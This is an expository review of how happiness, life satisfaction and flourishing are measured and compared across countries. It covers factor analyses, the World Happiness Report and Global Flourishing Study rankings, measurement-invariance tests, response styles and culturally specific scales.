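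| Group of countries | Income | Health | Education | Ladder explained | Pleasant feelings explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking and Catholic European | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 79% | 65% |
| Protestant European, Orthodox and Baltic | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 75% | 77% |
| Latin American | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.25 | 57% | 59% |
| African and Islamic | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 56% | 5% |
| Confucian and South Asian | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.37 | 52% | 2% |

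Whether the two kinds of measure agree about countries depends on which countries a researcher compares. In Europe and the Americas, the model explains pleasant feelings nearly as well as ladder ratings, even though Gallup asks about feelings with yes-or-no questions. In Africa, the Islamic countries and Asia, it explains more than half of the variation in ladder ratings but almost none in pleasant feelings.

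The UN gives the three parts of the index equal weight. Yin and colleagues tested whether the parts are also equally related to ladder ratings. Of the five cultural groups, this held only in the one made up of English-speaking countries and Catholic Europe. When they grouped countries by income instead, it held only in the richest third, where the estimates were 0.79 for income, 0.56 for health and 0.82 for education. In the English-speaking and Catholic group, the estimate for income is twice as large as either of the other two, and equality held only because the data were too imprecise to rule it out. The parts also correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.86, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

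Yin and colleagues interpret the estimates as differences in what societies want from development and propose using them as weights in an index for each culture, though they warn that the estimates are not necessarily causal. A weak link between schooling and ladder ratings could mean that people do not value schooling, but it could also arise because local schools are bad or graduates cannot find work. Sen's argument would also predict a weak link where people who never went to school have stopped missing it. In that case, the weights would count schooling least in the places that lack it most.

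### A factor analysis of 24 national indicators

The Human Development Index has only three parts, whereas Joshanloo and colleagues assembled 24 indicators to find out which of them rise and fall together across countries. Eleven came from Gallup surveys of 457,129 people between 2015 and 2017. These covered life satisfaction on the ladder, the life people expect in the future, four unpleasant feelings, enjoyment, smiling, rest, opportunities to make friends, and an index of eudaimonia. The eudaimonia index combines seven questions on learning, social support, respect, confidence that effort is rewarded, freedom, volunteering and helping strangers. Eight more came from the Legatum Prosperity Index, which combines official figures and survey answers on subjects such as education and governance. The last five were globalisation, income inequality, suicide, the burden of depression and the burden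 of anxiety.

For the 128 countries with complete data, three factors gave the clearest summary. Twenty of the indicators fitted them as expected:

| Factor | Indicators and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic progress | Globalisation 0.94, education 0.87, health 0.87, safety 0.85, economic quality 0.83, governance 0.82, business environment 0.79, **life satisfaction 0.77**, personal freedom 0.71, natural environment 0.63 |
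| Psycho-social functioning | Smiling or laughing 0.89, eudaimonia 0.80, expected future life 0.72, feeling well rested 0.70, enjoyment 0.60, opportunities to make friends 0.48 |
| Negative feelings | Stress 0.73, sadness 0.69, worry 0.68, anger 0.53 |

Life satisfaction is, surprisingly, the only purely subjective indicator on the first factor. It loads there at 0.77 and at only 0.25 on the second factor, which includes smiling. Joshanloo and colleagues suggest that the ladder leads people to think of their lives in economic terms. But the ladder's wording cannot be the whole explanation, because in older data from 88 countries, a plain question about satisfaction "these days" also loaded on the first factor, at 0.71. In those data, happiness and purpose in life loaded on the second factor, at 0.90 and 0.67. Purpose also had a loading of −0.54 on socio-economic progress, so people in poorer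 countries were more likely to report a purpose.

Joshanloo and colleagues conclude that researchers should not group life satisfaction and feelings together as subjective wellbeing when they compare countries. But some of the split between the two comes from the choice of indicators. Average ladder ratings and average pleasant feelings correlate at 0.55 in Yin and colleagues' data, close to the 0.58 that Jovanović and colleagues found among students. The ladder is even more closely related to prosperity, and nine of the indicators here measure prosperity or something near it. A study of individuals that included nine questions about income, housing and safety might also separate life satisfaction from mood.

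People's ratings of their expected future lives load on the second factor, although Gallup measures them with the same kind of ladder as their current lives. These ratings may reflect hope more than circumstances, since someone in a poor country can place herself low on the ladder today and expect to climb.

### Indicators that did not fit

Four indicators behaved strangely. A higher figure in the first column of the table means more of the problem.

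| Indicator | Socio-economic progress | Psycho-social functioning | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Depression | 0.57 | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Income inequality | −0.47 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Suicide | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.30 |

Recorded depression and anxiety rise with prosperity. The figures come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates the years of healthy life lost to each illness in each country. Joshanloo and colleagues suggest that people in rich countries suffer from a lack of meaning. This may explain the depression, but it fits anxiety badly, because countries with more anxiety score slightly higher on psycho-social functioning (correlation 0.25).

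Better records are a more likely explanation, since rich countries have more doctors to diagnose these illnesses and more surveys to count them. If the illnesses were really so much more common there, we might expect people in those countries to report more worry and sadness, but they report less. National scores for negative feelings have no correlation with recorded anxiety and a slightly negative one with depression (−0.15). This comparison is not decisive, because the minority of people with a depressive illness could grow while everyone else's mood improved.

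Suicide has no loading above 0.30 in size, and its largest one has the unexpected sign, meaning that people in countries with more suicide report slightly fewer unpleasant feelings. Joshanloo and colleagues repeat the suggestion that misery is hardest to bear among contented people, and mention that rich countries may offer less support to people whose lives go wrong. Incomplete records could also contribute, since officials may hide suicides where religion or law condemns them. In any case, an average based on a thousand people provides little information about the few who are in most danger.

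More unequal countries are less prosperous, but their people smile more. Latin America probably accounts for much of this, because many of its countries have large income gaps and people who laugh often, while several former communist countries have smaller gaps and people who smile less. If so, inequality itself may not make people more cheerful. The link is also weaker than the loading of 0.53 suggests, because the loading applies to countries with the same levels of the other two factors. Without that adjustment, the correlation between inequality and psycho-social functioning is 0.20.

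Joshanloo and colleagues removed these four indicators and repeated the analysis with 138 countries. The same three factors appeared and accounted for 68% of the variation in the remaining 20 indicators, with life satisfaction still on the first factor. Data from 2007 to 2012 gave nearly the same result, so the pattern does not depend on a few unusual years. But removing the indicators that fit badly makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. Suicide was one of those removed, and most people would include it in an account of how well a country is doing even though it does not correlate with the other indicators.

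The three factors produce very different lists of successful countries. In this table, 1 is always the best place.

| Country | Socio-economic progress (of 149) | Psycho-social functioning (of 152) | Fewest negative feelings (of 152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Lithuania | 41 | 134 | 33 |
| Philippines | 69 | 23 | 137 |
| Belarus | 91 | 143 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 130 | 46 | 72 |

Filipinos report a great deal of both laughter and distress, and Belarusians report little of either. Some of the results are hard to believe. People in Iraq and Syria, both at war, reported the most negative feelings, as expected, but people in Somalia reported some of the fewest. Uzbekistan ranked first on both psycho-social functioning and freedom from negative feelings. Joshanloo and colleagues accept that how people habitually answer surveys may have affected such results. People in some countries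 may also hesitate to complain to a stranger.

### The World Happiness Report 2026

The best-known ranking of countries uses the ladder alone. The *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), published by Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre with Gallup and a UN network, put Finland first for the ninth year in a row. Gallup contacts about 1,000 people a year in most countries, by telephone or face to face, according to the report's website. The ranking covers 147 countries and averages answers from 2023 to 2025.

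*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by their average scores. Finland came first with 7.76, followed by Iceland and Denmark at 7.54, Costa Rica at 7.44 and Sweden at 7.26. Afghanistan came last with 1.45. The top twenty are within one point of each other, so a small change in the average can move a country many places. Jamaica was 49th, but its true place could be anywhere from 30th to 73rd.

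The researchers use six factors to explain the scores in the ranking, not to calculate them, although press reports sometimes suggest otherwise. The factors are income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, generosity and corruption. Together with the year, they account for 76% of the variation in ladder ratings, 43% in pleasant feelings and 35% in unpleasant ones. Income and healthy life expectancy help to predict ladder ratings but not pleasant feelings. Having someone to count on and freedom to choose help to predict both.

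Four of the six factors are based on survey answers from the same people who rate their lives, and cheerful people might give favourable answers to everything. To check this, Helliwell and colleagues split each country's respondents at random and used the answers of one half to predict the ladder ratings of the other. The estimated effects fell by less than 6%. This largely rules out individual moods and habits as the explanation for the link between the factors and the ratings, but not a habit that a whole country shares, because both halves would have it.

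Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder to feelings for comparing countries because ladder ratings are more stable, vary more between countries and are more closely related to living conditions. The last reason will persuade only people who already think wellbeing should follow living conditions, because a ladder that mostly measured prosperity would show the same close relation. A ranking by pleasant feelings looks quite different, with six of its top ten countries in Latin America, two in Southeast Asia and only one in Western Europe.

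### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study covers many more parts of life in far fewer places. Gallup collected the first wave of answers, mostly in 2023, from 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories, including Hong Kong. Mainland China joined later. Researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years to see how individuals change. The World Happiness Report cannot track individuals, because it relies on Gallup's World Poll, which surveys different people each year. The Global Flourishing Study's organisers chose countries where fieldwork was practical and that together would cover much of the world's population and many religions. None is a low-income country.

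VanderWeele and colleagues average twelve answers, each from 0 to 10, into one flourishing score. Two questions each cover happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. They also calculate a score without the money questions, because money may be a cause of wellbeing rather than part of it. The table compares both scores with the World Happiness Report.

| Country | World Happiness Report, of 147 | Ladder place among the 22 | Flourishing without money, of 22 | Flourishing with money, of 22 |
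|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 1 | 18 | 13 |
| Israel | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mexico | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Philippines | 56 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 61 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 87 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 106 | 18 | 5 | 6 |

Israel and Mexico do well on both the ladder and flourishing, but they are exceptions. Across all 22 places, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.09 without the money questions and 0.02 with them, so knowing a country's rank on one barely helps to predict its rank on the other.

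### Why the leaders differ

The rankings differ partly because the surveys covered different countries. Finland, Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica were not in the Global Flourishing Study, so they could not lead it. That difference in coverage cannot explain why Sweden and Indonesia, which were in both surveys, rank in opposite positions.

Differences in the questions explain more of the disagreement between the two projects. In *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele (2025) notes that Sweden ranked second of the 22 countries for life evaluation and 19th for meaning. Both rankings come from the same survey, so differences in sampling or timing between the projects cannot explain the gap. Sweden fits a wider pattern in which richer countries tend to report less meaning, which also appeared in the older Gallup data as the negative loading for purpose. Middle-income countries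 often score higher on meaning, relationships and character, which six of the twelve questions cover. VanderWeele also cites research in which the ladder question made people think more about money and status than about relationships.

Indonesia shows how much wording can matter, even when the questions are about life as a whole. Of the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study, it had the highest average life satisfaction, but it ranks 14th among the same 22 on the World Happiness Report's ladder. A person can be content with a modest life and still place it well below the best one she can imagine. This case conflicts with the factor analysis, in which answers to the two kinds of question were correlated. The surveys also differed in how and when they reached people, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

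The flourishing score also depends on which questions it includes. One of the two character questions asks people whether they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations, which may concern morality more than wellbeing. Helliwell and colleagues reject indexes because any index reflects the judgement of whoever designed it, and they would rather leave that judgement to respondents. But if the picture of a ladder directs people's attention to money, the researchers have still influenced what respondents consider.

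All of these comparisons assume that a 7 means much the same in Sweden as in Indonesia. Japan's last place on flourishing could partly reflect respondents' reluctance to choose high numbers. VanderWeele and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the result, because Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers. But they call their list "ordered means" and warn against treating it as a ranking, since people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently.

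## Whether the same question means the same thing in every country

If people in two countries read a question or use its scale differently, the national averages can differ even when people are equally satisfied. Researchers have looked for this problem most thoroughly in the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Answers to its five statements are correlated almost everywhere, but equally satisfied people in different countries often answer some of them differently. Comparisons of national averages are therefore less trustworthy than comparisons of what correlates with life satisfaction.

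### An equation for one answer

Researchers usually describe a person's answer to a question like this:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

Here the factor is the person's life satisfaction, scored so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The intercept is then the answer we expect from someone of average satisfaction, and the loading is how many points the answer rises with each further standard deviation. The error covers everything else, such as a misread word, and averages about zero over many people.

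Suppose people in two countries are equally satisfied, at 0.5 on average. They rate the statement "The conditions of my life are excellent" from 1 to 7, and the loading is 1.2 in both countries. In country A, the word for "excellent" is an everyday one, and the intercept is 4.6. In country B, the nearest word is closer in meaning to "perfect", so people hesitate to agree, and the intercept is 3.8.

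average answer in A = 4.6 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 5.2

average answer in B = 3.8 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 4.4

People in country B score 0.8 points lower on this statement although they are just as satisfied. If the other four statements work identically in both countries, B's average across all five is 0.16 points lower.

Unequal loadings can change which country looks happier, even when people in both are equally satisfied. Suppose both intercepts are 4.6, but the loading is 1.2 in A and 0.6 in B. When underlying satisfaction is 0.5 in both countries, the average answer is 5.2 in A and 4.9 in B. When it is −0.5 in both, the average answer is 4.0 in A and 4.3 in B. A pay rise that increased satisfaction equally in both countries would also appear to have twice the effect in A.

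Measurement invariance has three main levels, and each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | Whether the answers group together in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings | How closely satisfaction is related to other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average satisfaction |

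Scalar invariance is rare when there are many countries, so researchers often accept partial invariance, which requires equal intercepts for at least two questions and lets the others vary. Any comparison of averages then depends on those questions working the same way in every country.

To test each level, researchers first let every country have its own loadings and intercepts. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. With many countries, a common rule allows one common measure of fit, which has a maximum of 1, to fall by about 0.020 at the first step and 0.010 at the second.

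### Tests of the Satisfaction With Life Scale

Most early tests compared only two or three countries. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 review of 27 studies, in which only one of 11 comparisons between cultures supported equal intercepts, whereas more than half of the comparisons between men and women did. It also describes a study of adolescents in 24 countries and regions. The five statements formed a single factor in 19 of them, provided the model allowed for an extra connection between the two statements about the past. Even partial equality of intercepts held in only nine.

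Two larger studies tested adults. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *Measurement Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale Across 26 Countries*, analysed answers from 7,004 managers, none of them in Africa, the Middle East, or South or Central Asia. Swami and colleagues covered a much wider range of countries, with 56,968 people in 65 nations answering in 40 languages between November 2020 and February 2022. They counted each language group within a country separately, which made 72 groups. The table shows how much fit fell at each step.

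| Groups compared | Fall with equal loadings (limit 0.020) | Further fall with equal intercepts (limit 0.010) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in 26 countries | 0.015 | 0.072 |
| 72 national groups | 0.022 | 0.108 |
| 40 languages | 0.015 | 0.087 |
| Women, men and other genders | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Three age groups | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The single-factor model fitted well in every group. When Swami and colleagues tested for equal loadings across the 72 national groups, the result slightly exceeded the limit, but they accepted it as close enough. Equal loadings allow them to compare what is associated with life satisfaction in different countries. Among individuals, feeling financially secure compared with others of the same age accounted for about 9% of the variation in life satisfaction, and having a partner accounted for about 1%.

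The data failed the test of equal intercepts by a wide margin. Swami and colleagues then examined each statement using alignment, which minimizes the number of large differences between groups. Depending on the statement, the intercept was the same in 38 to 47 of the 72 groups. All five intercepts were the same in 11 groups, and all five loadings were also the same in seven of those: Cyprus, Lithuania, Serbia, Slovenia, and the people who answered in English in Canada, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates.

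Swami and colleagues nevertheless report partial scalar invariance after leaving out Iraq and Nigeria, where the model fitted badly, and Arabic speakers in the United Arab Emirates, whose answers had a reliability of only 0.47. For the remaining 69 groups, they required equal intercepts only for "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". This made the fit worse by 0.014, still above the limit of 0.010. The first statement is also an odd choice, because its intercept matched in only 38 groups. The result therefore supports rough comparisons of national averages but not a precise ranking.

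The choice of participants is also a problem for any ranking from these data. Researchers recruited whoever they could reach, mostly online and during the pandemic. The Japanese group, for example, was 360 women with an average age of 49. Japan ranked near the bottom, but this sample could not show whether Japanese people in general were dissatisfied, even with a perfect questionnaire.

### How much unequal intercepts change the results

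Jang and colleagues ranked their 26 countries twice, once by the simple average of the five statements and once after letting the intercepts of three statements vary. The two rankings correlated at 0.95. Chile came first and Spain last in both. Their simple averages were 5.54 and 3.56, a gap far larger than the 0.16 in the example above. But Argentina (4.97) and Canada (4.85), which were neighbours in the simple ranking, differed by less than 0.16. After the adjustment, Taiwan rose from 18th to 10th and Australia fell from 12th to 16th.

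The correlation is high partly because both rankings use the same answers. The adjusted ranking also assumes that the two remaining statements work equally well in every country. Swami and colleagues later used the same two statements. Jang and colleagues advise against comparing countries by their simple averages.

*Measurement Invariance of Personal Well-being Index (PWI-8) across 26 Countries*, by Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues, found much the same with a different questionnaire. More than 5,500 university students rated their satisfaction with eight areas of life, such as health, safety and religion. The researchers had to let 74 of the 208 intercepts, about a third, differ between countries before the model fitted acceptably. The adjusted national averages still correlated at 0.95 with the simple ones.

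Questions about feelings have similar problems. *Positive and Negative Emotional Experiences in Adolescents across 32 Countries* (Jovanović, Adams and colleagues, 2025) tested the twelve feeling words of the SPANE with 17,489 adolescents. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings formed two separate factors in 29 of the 32 countries, but only some of the loadings were equal across countries. The paper also cites a study of adults in 13 countries in which "sad", "afraid" and "angry" worked differently from place to place. General words such as "good" and "bad" may be easier to translate than the names of particular emotions.

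### Why the intercepts differ

In the study of managers, the three statements with unequal intercepts were "The conditions of my life are excellent", "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Swami and colleagues suggest that "excellent" means slightly different things in different languages, or that people in some places think a life can be satisfying without excellent conditions.

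The other two statements are about the past. Jang and colleagues cite research by Shigehiro Oishi, who found that Chinese students were less likely to agree with these statements than otherwise equally satisfied American students. Oishi suggested that East Asians play down their achievements out of modesty, or that they keep raising their standards and so judge the past more harshly. The results from students in the 26-country study fit this pattern, since in Asian countries the intercept for satisfaction with achievements differed more often than the intercept for any other area. Countries with older managers also had higher intercepts for having got the important things in life, perhaps because older people have had more time to get them.

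Translation could explain some of the differences. Swami and colleagues compared people who had answered in different languages within the same country. The test for equal intercepts failed in all six countries where they could run it, though only narrowly in Canada, China and India. But the groups differed in more than language. In the Philippines, everyone who answered in English was a man, while 73% of those who answered in Tagalog were women. Sex made little difference to the intercepts overall, but the groups may have differed in other ways too.

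Measurement differences between national groups can disappear when everyone answers in the same language. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (Joshanloo, 2022) tested a Dutch version of the scale on 5,369 people in the Netherlands and found equal loadings and intercepts across national backgrounds. This suggests that language or local circumstances cause the measurement differences between countries, though people who can answer a questionnaire in Dutch may also have come to judge their lives much as their neighbours do.

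### A network of twelve flourishing questions

The life satisfaction statements all require much the same judgement, so it is not very surprising that people's answers to them are closely related. Flourishing scales cover different parts of life, and how closely these are related varies much more between countries.

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, analysed answers to the Global Flourishing Study's twelve flourishing questions from 202,898 people in 22 countries. They compared six models of the answers, most of which used factors, and chose a network without factors because it fitted best. Each question is a point in this network, and each link is a partial correlation, which measures how closely the answers to two questions are related among people who answer the other ten alike.

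Life satisfaction and a sense of purpose, for example, have an ordinary correlation of 0.407. Both are also related to the feeling that the things one does are worthwhile, which correlates at 0.603 with satisfaction and 0.523 with purpose. If we hold only that feeling constant, the partial correlation between satisfaction and purpose is

(0.407 − 0.603 × 0.523) / √((1 − 0.603²) × (1 − 0.523²)) = 0.13

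The link between having a clear purpose and being satisfied is practically zero in the network, which holds all ten other answers constant. People with a clear purpose tend to be more satisfied, but they are no more satisfied than those without one who answer the other questions the same way, including how worthwhile they find their activities. Zambelli and colleagues caution that their data come from a single point in time and cannot show what causes what.

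When the researchers combined all the countries, 51 of the 66 possible links between questions were clearly positive and none was clearly negative. The strongest links joined questions on the same subject, such as the two about money worries (0.65) and the two about relationships (0.55). The least connected question was whether people are always able to give up some happiness now for more later. Answers to the other eleven questions accounted for only 20% of the variation in answers to this one, compared with 52% for life satisfaction.

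Separate networks for each country fitted the data better than one shared network. The differences between countries were not trivial, although with 200,000 people even trivial differences would produce that result. With the other answers held constant, good mental health was strongly linked to happiness in Australia (0.36), barely linked to it in Tanzania (0.03) and not linked to it in Nigeria. Ordinary correlations also varied widely. The table gives the average correlation between the twelve questions in some of the countries.

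| Country | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.22 |
| Kenya | 0.23 |
| India | 0.26 |
| Germany | 0.33 |
| Sweden | 0.45 |
| United States | 0.46 |
| Hong Kong | 0.67 |

These differences affect how well one score can represent all twelve answers. If the correlations within a country are roughly equal, the first eigenvalue is about 1 + 11 × the average correlation, and all the eigenvalues sum to 12. A single combination of the answers would then account for about 70% of the variation in Hong Kong but only 29% in Egypt. The evidence that flourishing is one thing would therefore be much stronger in Hong Kong than in Egypt, although people in both places answered the same questions.

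The parts of life may really be more closely connected in Hong Kong. Zambelli and colleagues mention differences in age and in how individualistic a society is as possible reasons. They add that people in different countries may understand and answer the questions differently.

### Answering habits

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. All five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale are favourable, so these people look more satisfied than they are. Other people avoid the ends of the scale, choosing 6 instead of 7 and 2 instead of 1. In the equation, a habit of agreeing raises the intercepts, while avoiding extremes mostly lowers the loadings because answers change less as satisfaction changes. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese respondents use extreme answers less than Americans do.

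Habits can also affect correlations. Suppose that a habit of choosing high or low numbers for everything accounts for a share *s* of the variation in every answer and is unrelated to how people are really doing:

observed correlation = *s* + (1 − *s*) × correlation without the habit

If Swedes had no such habit and people in Hong Kong were otherwise like them, *s* would have to be 0.40 to raise the average correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. That is large for a habit, so the habit probably explains only part of the gap. Egypt's low figure needs a different explanation, such as hurried or confused answers. By Spearman's formula, the Egyptian answers would have to be half as reliable as the Swedish ones for noise alone to explain the difference.

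Researchers have several ways to correct for these habits, and each has a weakness:

- They can balance favourable statements with unfavourable ones, as Margolis and colleagues did in their life-satisfaction scale. Someone who rates every statement one point too high then gains a point on the favourable ones and loses a point on the unfavourable ones. This does nothing about people who avoid extremes.
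- They can add a factor for the habit to the statistical model. Zambelli and colleagues tried a network with an extra factor of this kind. It fitted about as well as the network without one, but the calculation had trouble reaching a stable solution, so it does not settle how much the habit matters.
- They can subtract each person's average answer across many questions. But people who are doing well in every respect also give high answers throughout, and the correction removes that too. Schimmack had the same difficulty with students who reported being satisfied with everything.
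- They can ask everyone to rate the same fictional person's life. If people in one country rate that person lower, they may be using the numbers more strictly. This works only if they judge the fictional person by the same standards as themselves.

Invariance tests can detect an answering habit only if it affects some questions more than others. Suppose all five statements have a loading of 1.2 and people in one country mark every answer 0.6 points too low out of modesty. Their answers will match those of people whose satisfaction is half a standard deviation lower, because 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The intercepts will appear equal, the scale will pass the test, and researchers will conclude that the country is less satisfied. Oishi could detect a difference between Chinese and American students because it was larger for the two statements about the past, but would have missed any modesty that affected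 all five statements equally.

### Questions that work everywhere but may not matter everywhere

People can also give the same answer to a question while thinking about different things. Swami and colleagues describe interviews in which Germans connected life satisfaction with basic needs, such as housing, while Chinese participants spoke of good living conditions, such as a high income. In other research, older men in Britain talked about adjustment and contentment, while older men in India talked about closeness to their children. The Satisfaction With Life Scale allows for this by letting people judge their lives by their own standards. Equal loadings show that the scale's five statements express one overall judgement in each country, but people may reach that judgement for different reasons.

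These tests also cannot show that a question is about something important. Five well-translated statements about how proud people are of their handwriting might form a single factor in 65 countries, with equal loadings and even equal intercepts. They would measure pride in handwriting very well, but hardly anyone would think they measured how well a life is going. Similarly, a flourishing scale can pass every test in a country where people would never have chosen its questions. Zambelli and colleagues acknowledge that their twelve questions may leave out things important to flourishing in particular places.

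## Ideas of a good life that the standard scales leave out

Researchers in North America and Europe wrote most of the questions discussed so far, and others translated them. Some researchers have instead started from Japanese ideas of happiness, asked people for their own definitions, or compared vocabularies. People in very different places mention pleasant feelings and close relationships, but they differ more over how much happiness is worth having, how important harmony is, and whether to judge one person's life or a whole family's.

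### Exporting a questionnaire or starting from local ideas

Lomas, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *The development of the Global Flourishing Study questionnaire*, distinguish between studying people in more countries and using ideas from more countries. The Global Flourishing Study has mostly done the first. Teams at two American universities, Harvard and Baylor, compiled its first 103 questions, and scholars around the world later commented on them. Its questions about balance and inner peace came from a project that Gallup runs with a Japanese foundation. But the study's framework is Western, and Lomas and colleagues accept that critics may see this as a limitation.

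Even if an exported questionnaire works equally well in every country, people might have described a good life differently without it, so similar answers are poor evidence that they think alike. For *Pleasure, meaning or spirituality*, researchers gave the same scales to 2,615 people in 12 countries. Happiness had the same structure in all of them, and pursuing meaning predicted life satisfaction better than pursuing pleasure or spirituality. But the researchers judged all three pursuits by life satisfaction, so someone who thinks a life of worship is good whether or not it satisfies her had no way to say so.

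Researchers can instead start from what people in one place think happiness is and write questions about that. If scales developed this way in different places rank people in the same order, the agreement cannot come from a shared list of questions. Psychologists call exported measures "etic" and locally developed ones "emic". A purely local scale is hard to use for comparing countries, so some researchers give scales from two cultures to people in many others.

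### Interdependent happiness

The psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida published the best-known scale of this kind in Japan in 2015. Interdependent happiness means getting on well with other people, having an untroubled life and doing about as well as everyone else. The scale has nine statements in three groups:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Relationships | I and those around me are happy |
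| An untroubled life | I do not have any concerns or anxieties |
| Ordinariness | My life is just as happy as that of others around me |

*Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the Japanese scale with the Subjective Happiness Scale, an American questionnaire that asks people whether they are more or less happy than their peers. A salesman might earn three times as much as his brothers and enjoy it, although they now avoid him. He would probably score high on the American scale, because he is happier than the people he compares himself with. He would score lower on the Japanese one, which asks whether the people around him are happy too.

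Psychologists and graduate students brainstormed the Japanese scale's 29 draft statements from a theory of Japanese happiness, so the scale does not simply record what ordinary Japanese people say. The researchers also expected it to correlate with life satisfaction, and it did, at 0.61 among 216 Japanese students. Mosca, Maricchiolo and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that the two are closely related but not redundant.

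### A Japanese and an American scale in 63 countries

Gardiner and colleagues gave the Japanese and American scales to 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries and 42 languages. After correction for noise, the two scales correlated at 0.79 in the whole sample, and they correlated positively in every country. Margolis and colleagues found the same correlation between pleasant feeling and life satisfaction, so the Japanese and American scales agree about as well as two Western scales do. The table shows how much the results varied.

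| Country | Reliability, American scale | Reliability, Japanese scale | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| United Kingdom | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Senegal | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Japan | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Uganda | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Indonesia | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The two scales had a correlation of 0.31 in Indonesia, so about two Indonesians in five would be above the middle on one scale and below it on the other. The scales agreed more closely in countries with higher human development and in those culturally closer to the United States.

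The American scale was also more reliable in such countries. Its reliability correlated at 0.76 with the Human Development Index, compared with 0.27 for the Japanese scale. Gardiner and colleagues infer that happiness as a purely personal matter is a more coherent idea in the West, while interdependent happiness makes sense more widely.

Awkward wording could explain much of this. The last of the American scale's four questions is reversed. It describes people who are generally not very happy and asks how well the description fits. In Kenya, Vietnam and Pakistan, the happiness factor accounted for 59% to 87% of the variation in answers to the first question, but only 2% to 7% for the last. Even in the United States, it accounted for only 32% for the last question. The Japanese scale has no reversed questions that might confuse people. But wording doesn't explain why, in India and Senegal,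 the factor accounted for less than half of the variation in answers to the other three questions as well.

Both scales were least reliable in the African countries. Gardiner and colleagues suggest that neither idea of happiness suits those countries particularly well. But the Japanese scale's average reliability there was 0.81, which is good by ordinary standards, and the two scales correlated at 0.82 in South Africa. The researchers had no scale developed in Africa, so they could not tell what these two might leave out.

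### Combining the measures in 49 countries

It seems unfair to compare two countries by life satisfaction alone if people in one care most about being satisfied with their lives and people in the other care most about their families living in harmony. Krys, Haas and colleagues (2022) tried to let each country set its own standard in *Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being*. They collected answers from 12,888 people, 85% of them students, in 49 countries between 2017 and 2019.

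Participants answered the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the Interdependent Happiness Scale, first about themselves and then about their families, which made four measures. They also said how an ideal or perfect person would answer each one, from 1 to 9. The researchers turned each country's average ideals into weights:

weight of a measure = ideal rating for that measure / sum of the four ideal ratings

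Take a country with these averages:

| Measure | Ideal | Weight | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own life satisfaction | 6.8 | 22.7% | 5.2 |
| Family life satisfaction | 7.4 | 24.7% | 5.6 |
| Own interdependent happiness | 7.6 | 25.3% | 6.0 |
| Family interdependent happiness | 8.2 | 27.3% | 6.2 |

Multiplying each actual score by its weight and adding the results gives 5.77. With equal weights of 25% the score would be 5.75, and with personal life satisfaction alone it would be 5.2. Asking about more things therefore raises the score by 0.55, and using the country's own weights adds only another 0.02.

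The real weights were just as close to equal. The most extreme were in Japan, where personal life satisfaction had a weight of 22.5% and family interdependent happiness 27.1%. The ideals themselves can differ more than these weights suggest, because each weight is an ideal divided by the sum of all four. Japanese participants' ideal for personal life satisfaction was about a sixth lower than their ideal for family interdependent happiness, but the weights differed by only 4.6 percentage points.

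Krys and colleagues compared the new ranking with one based on personal life satisfaction and found that 36 countries moved by fewer than three places and 12 moved further. Malaysia rose 19 places, Norway rose 15 and France fell 13. Krys and colleagues attribute these moves partly to the weights, but Norway's weight for personal life satisfaction was 24.4%, too close to 25% to matter, so the extra questions must account for nearly all of its rise. Norway is also an individualist country, so collectivist countries are not the only ones that rise under the new measure.

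Krys and colleagues also argue that life satisfaction underestimates wellbeing in many countries. The gap was largest in Georgia, Japan, China and South Korea, where people scored over 0.7 points lower on life satisfaction than on interdependent happiness. This argument assumes that a 6 means the same on both scales, but it may simply be harder to agree with a life satisfaction item such as the one about changing almost nothing in one's life. The two scales still rank countries similarly, with national averages that correlated at 0.88.

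Among countries with similar incomes, those with more individualist cultures had higher life satisfaction but not clearly higher scores on the combined measure. Krys and colleagues take this as a sign that the combined measure is less biased. But individualism might make people's lives better or worse, and a fair measure would then reflect that.

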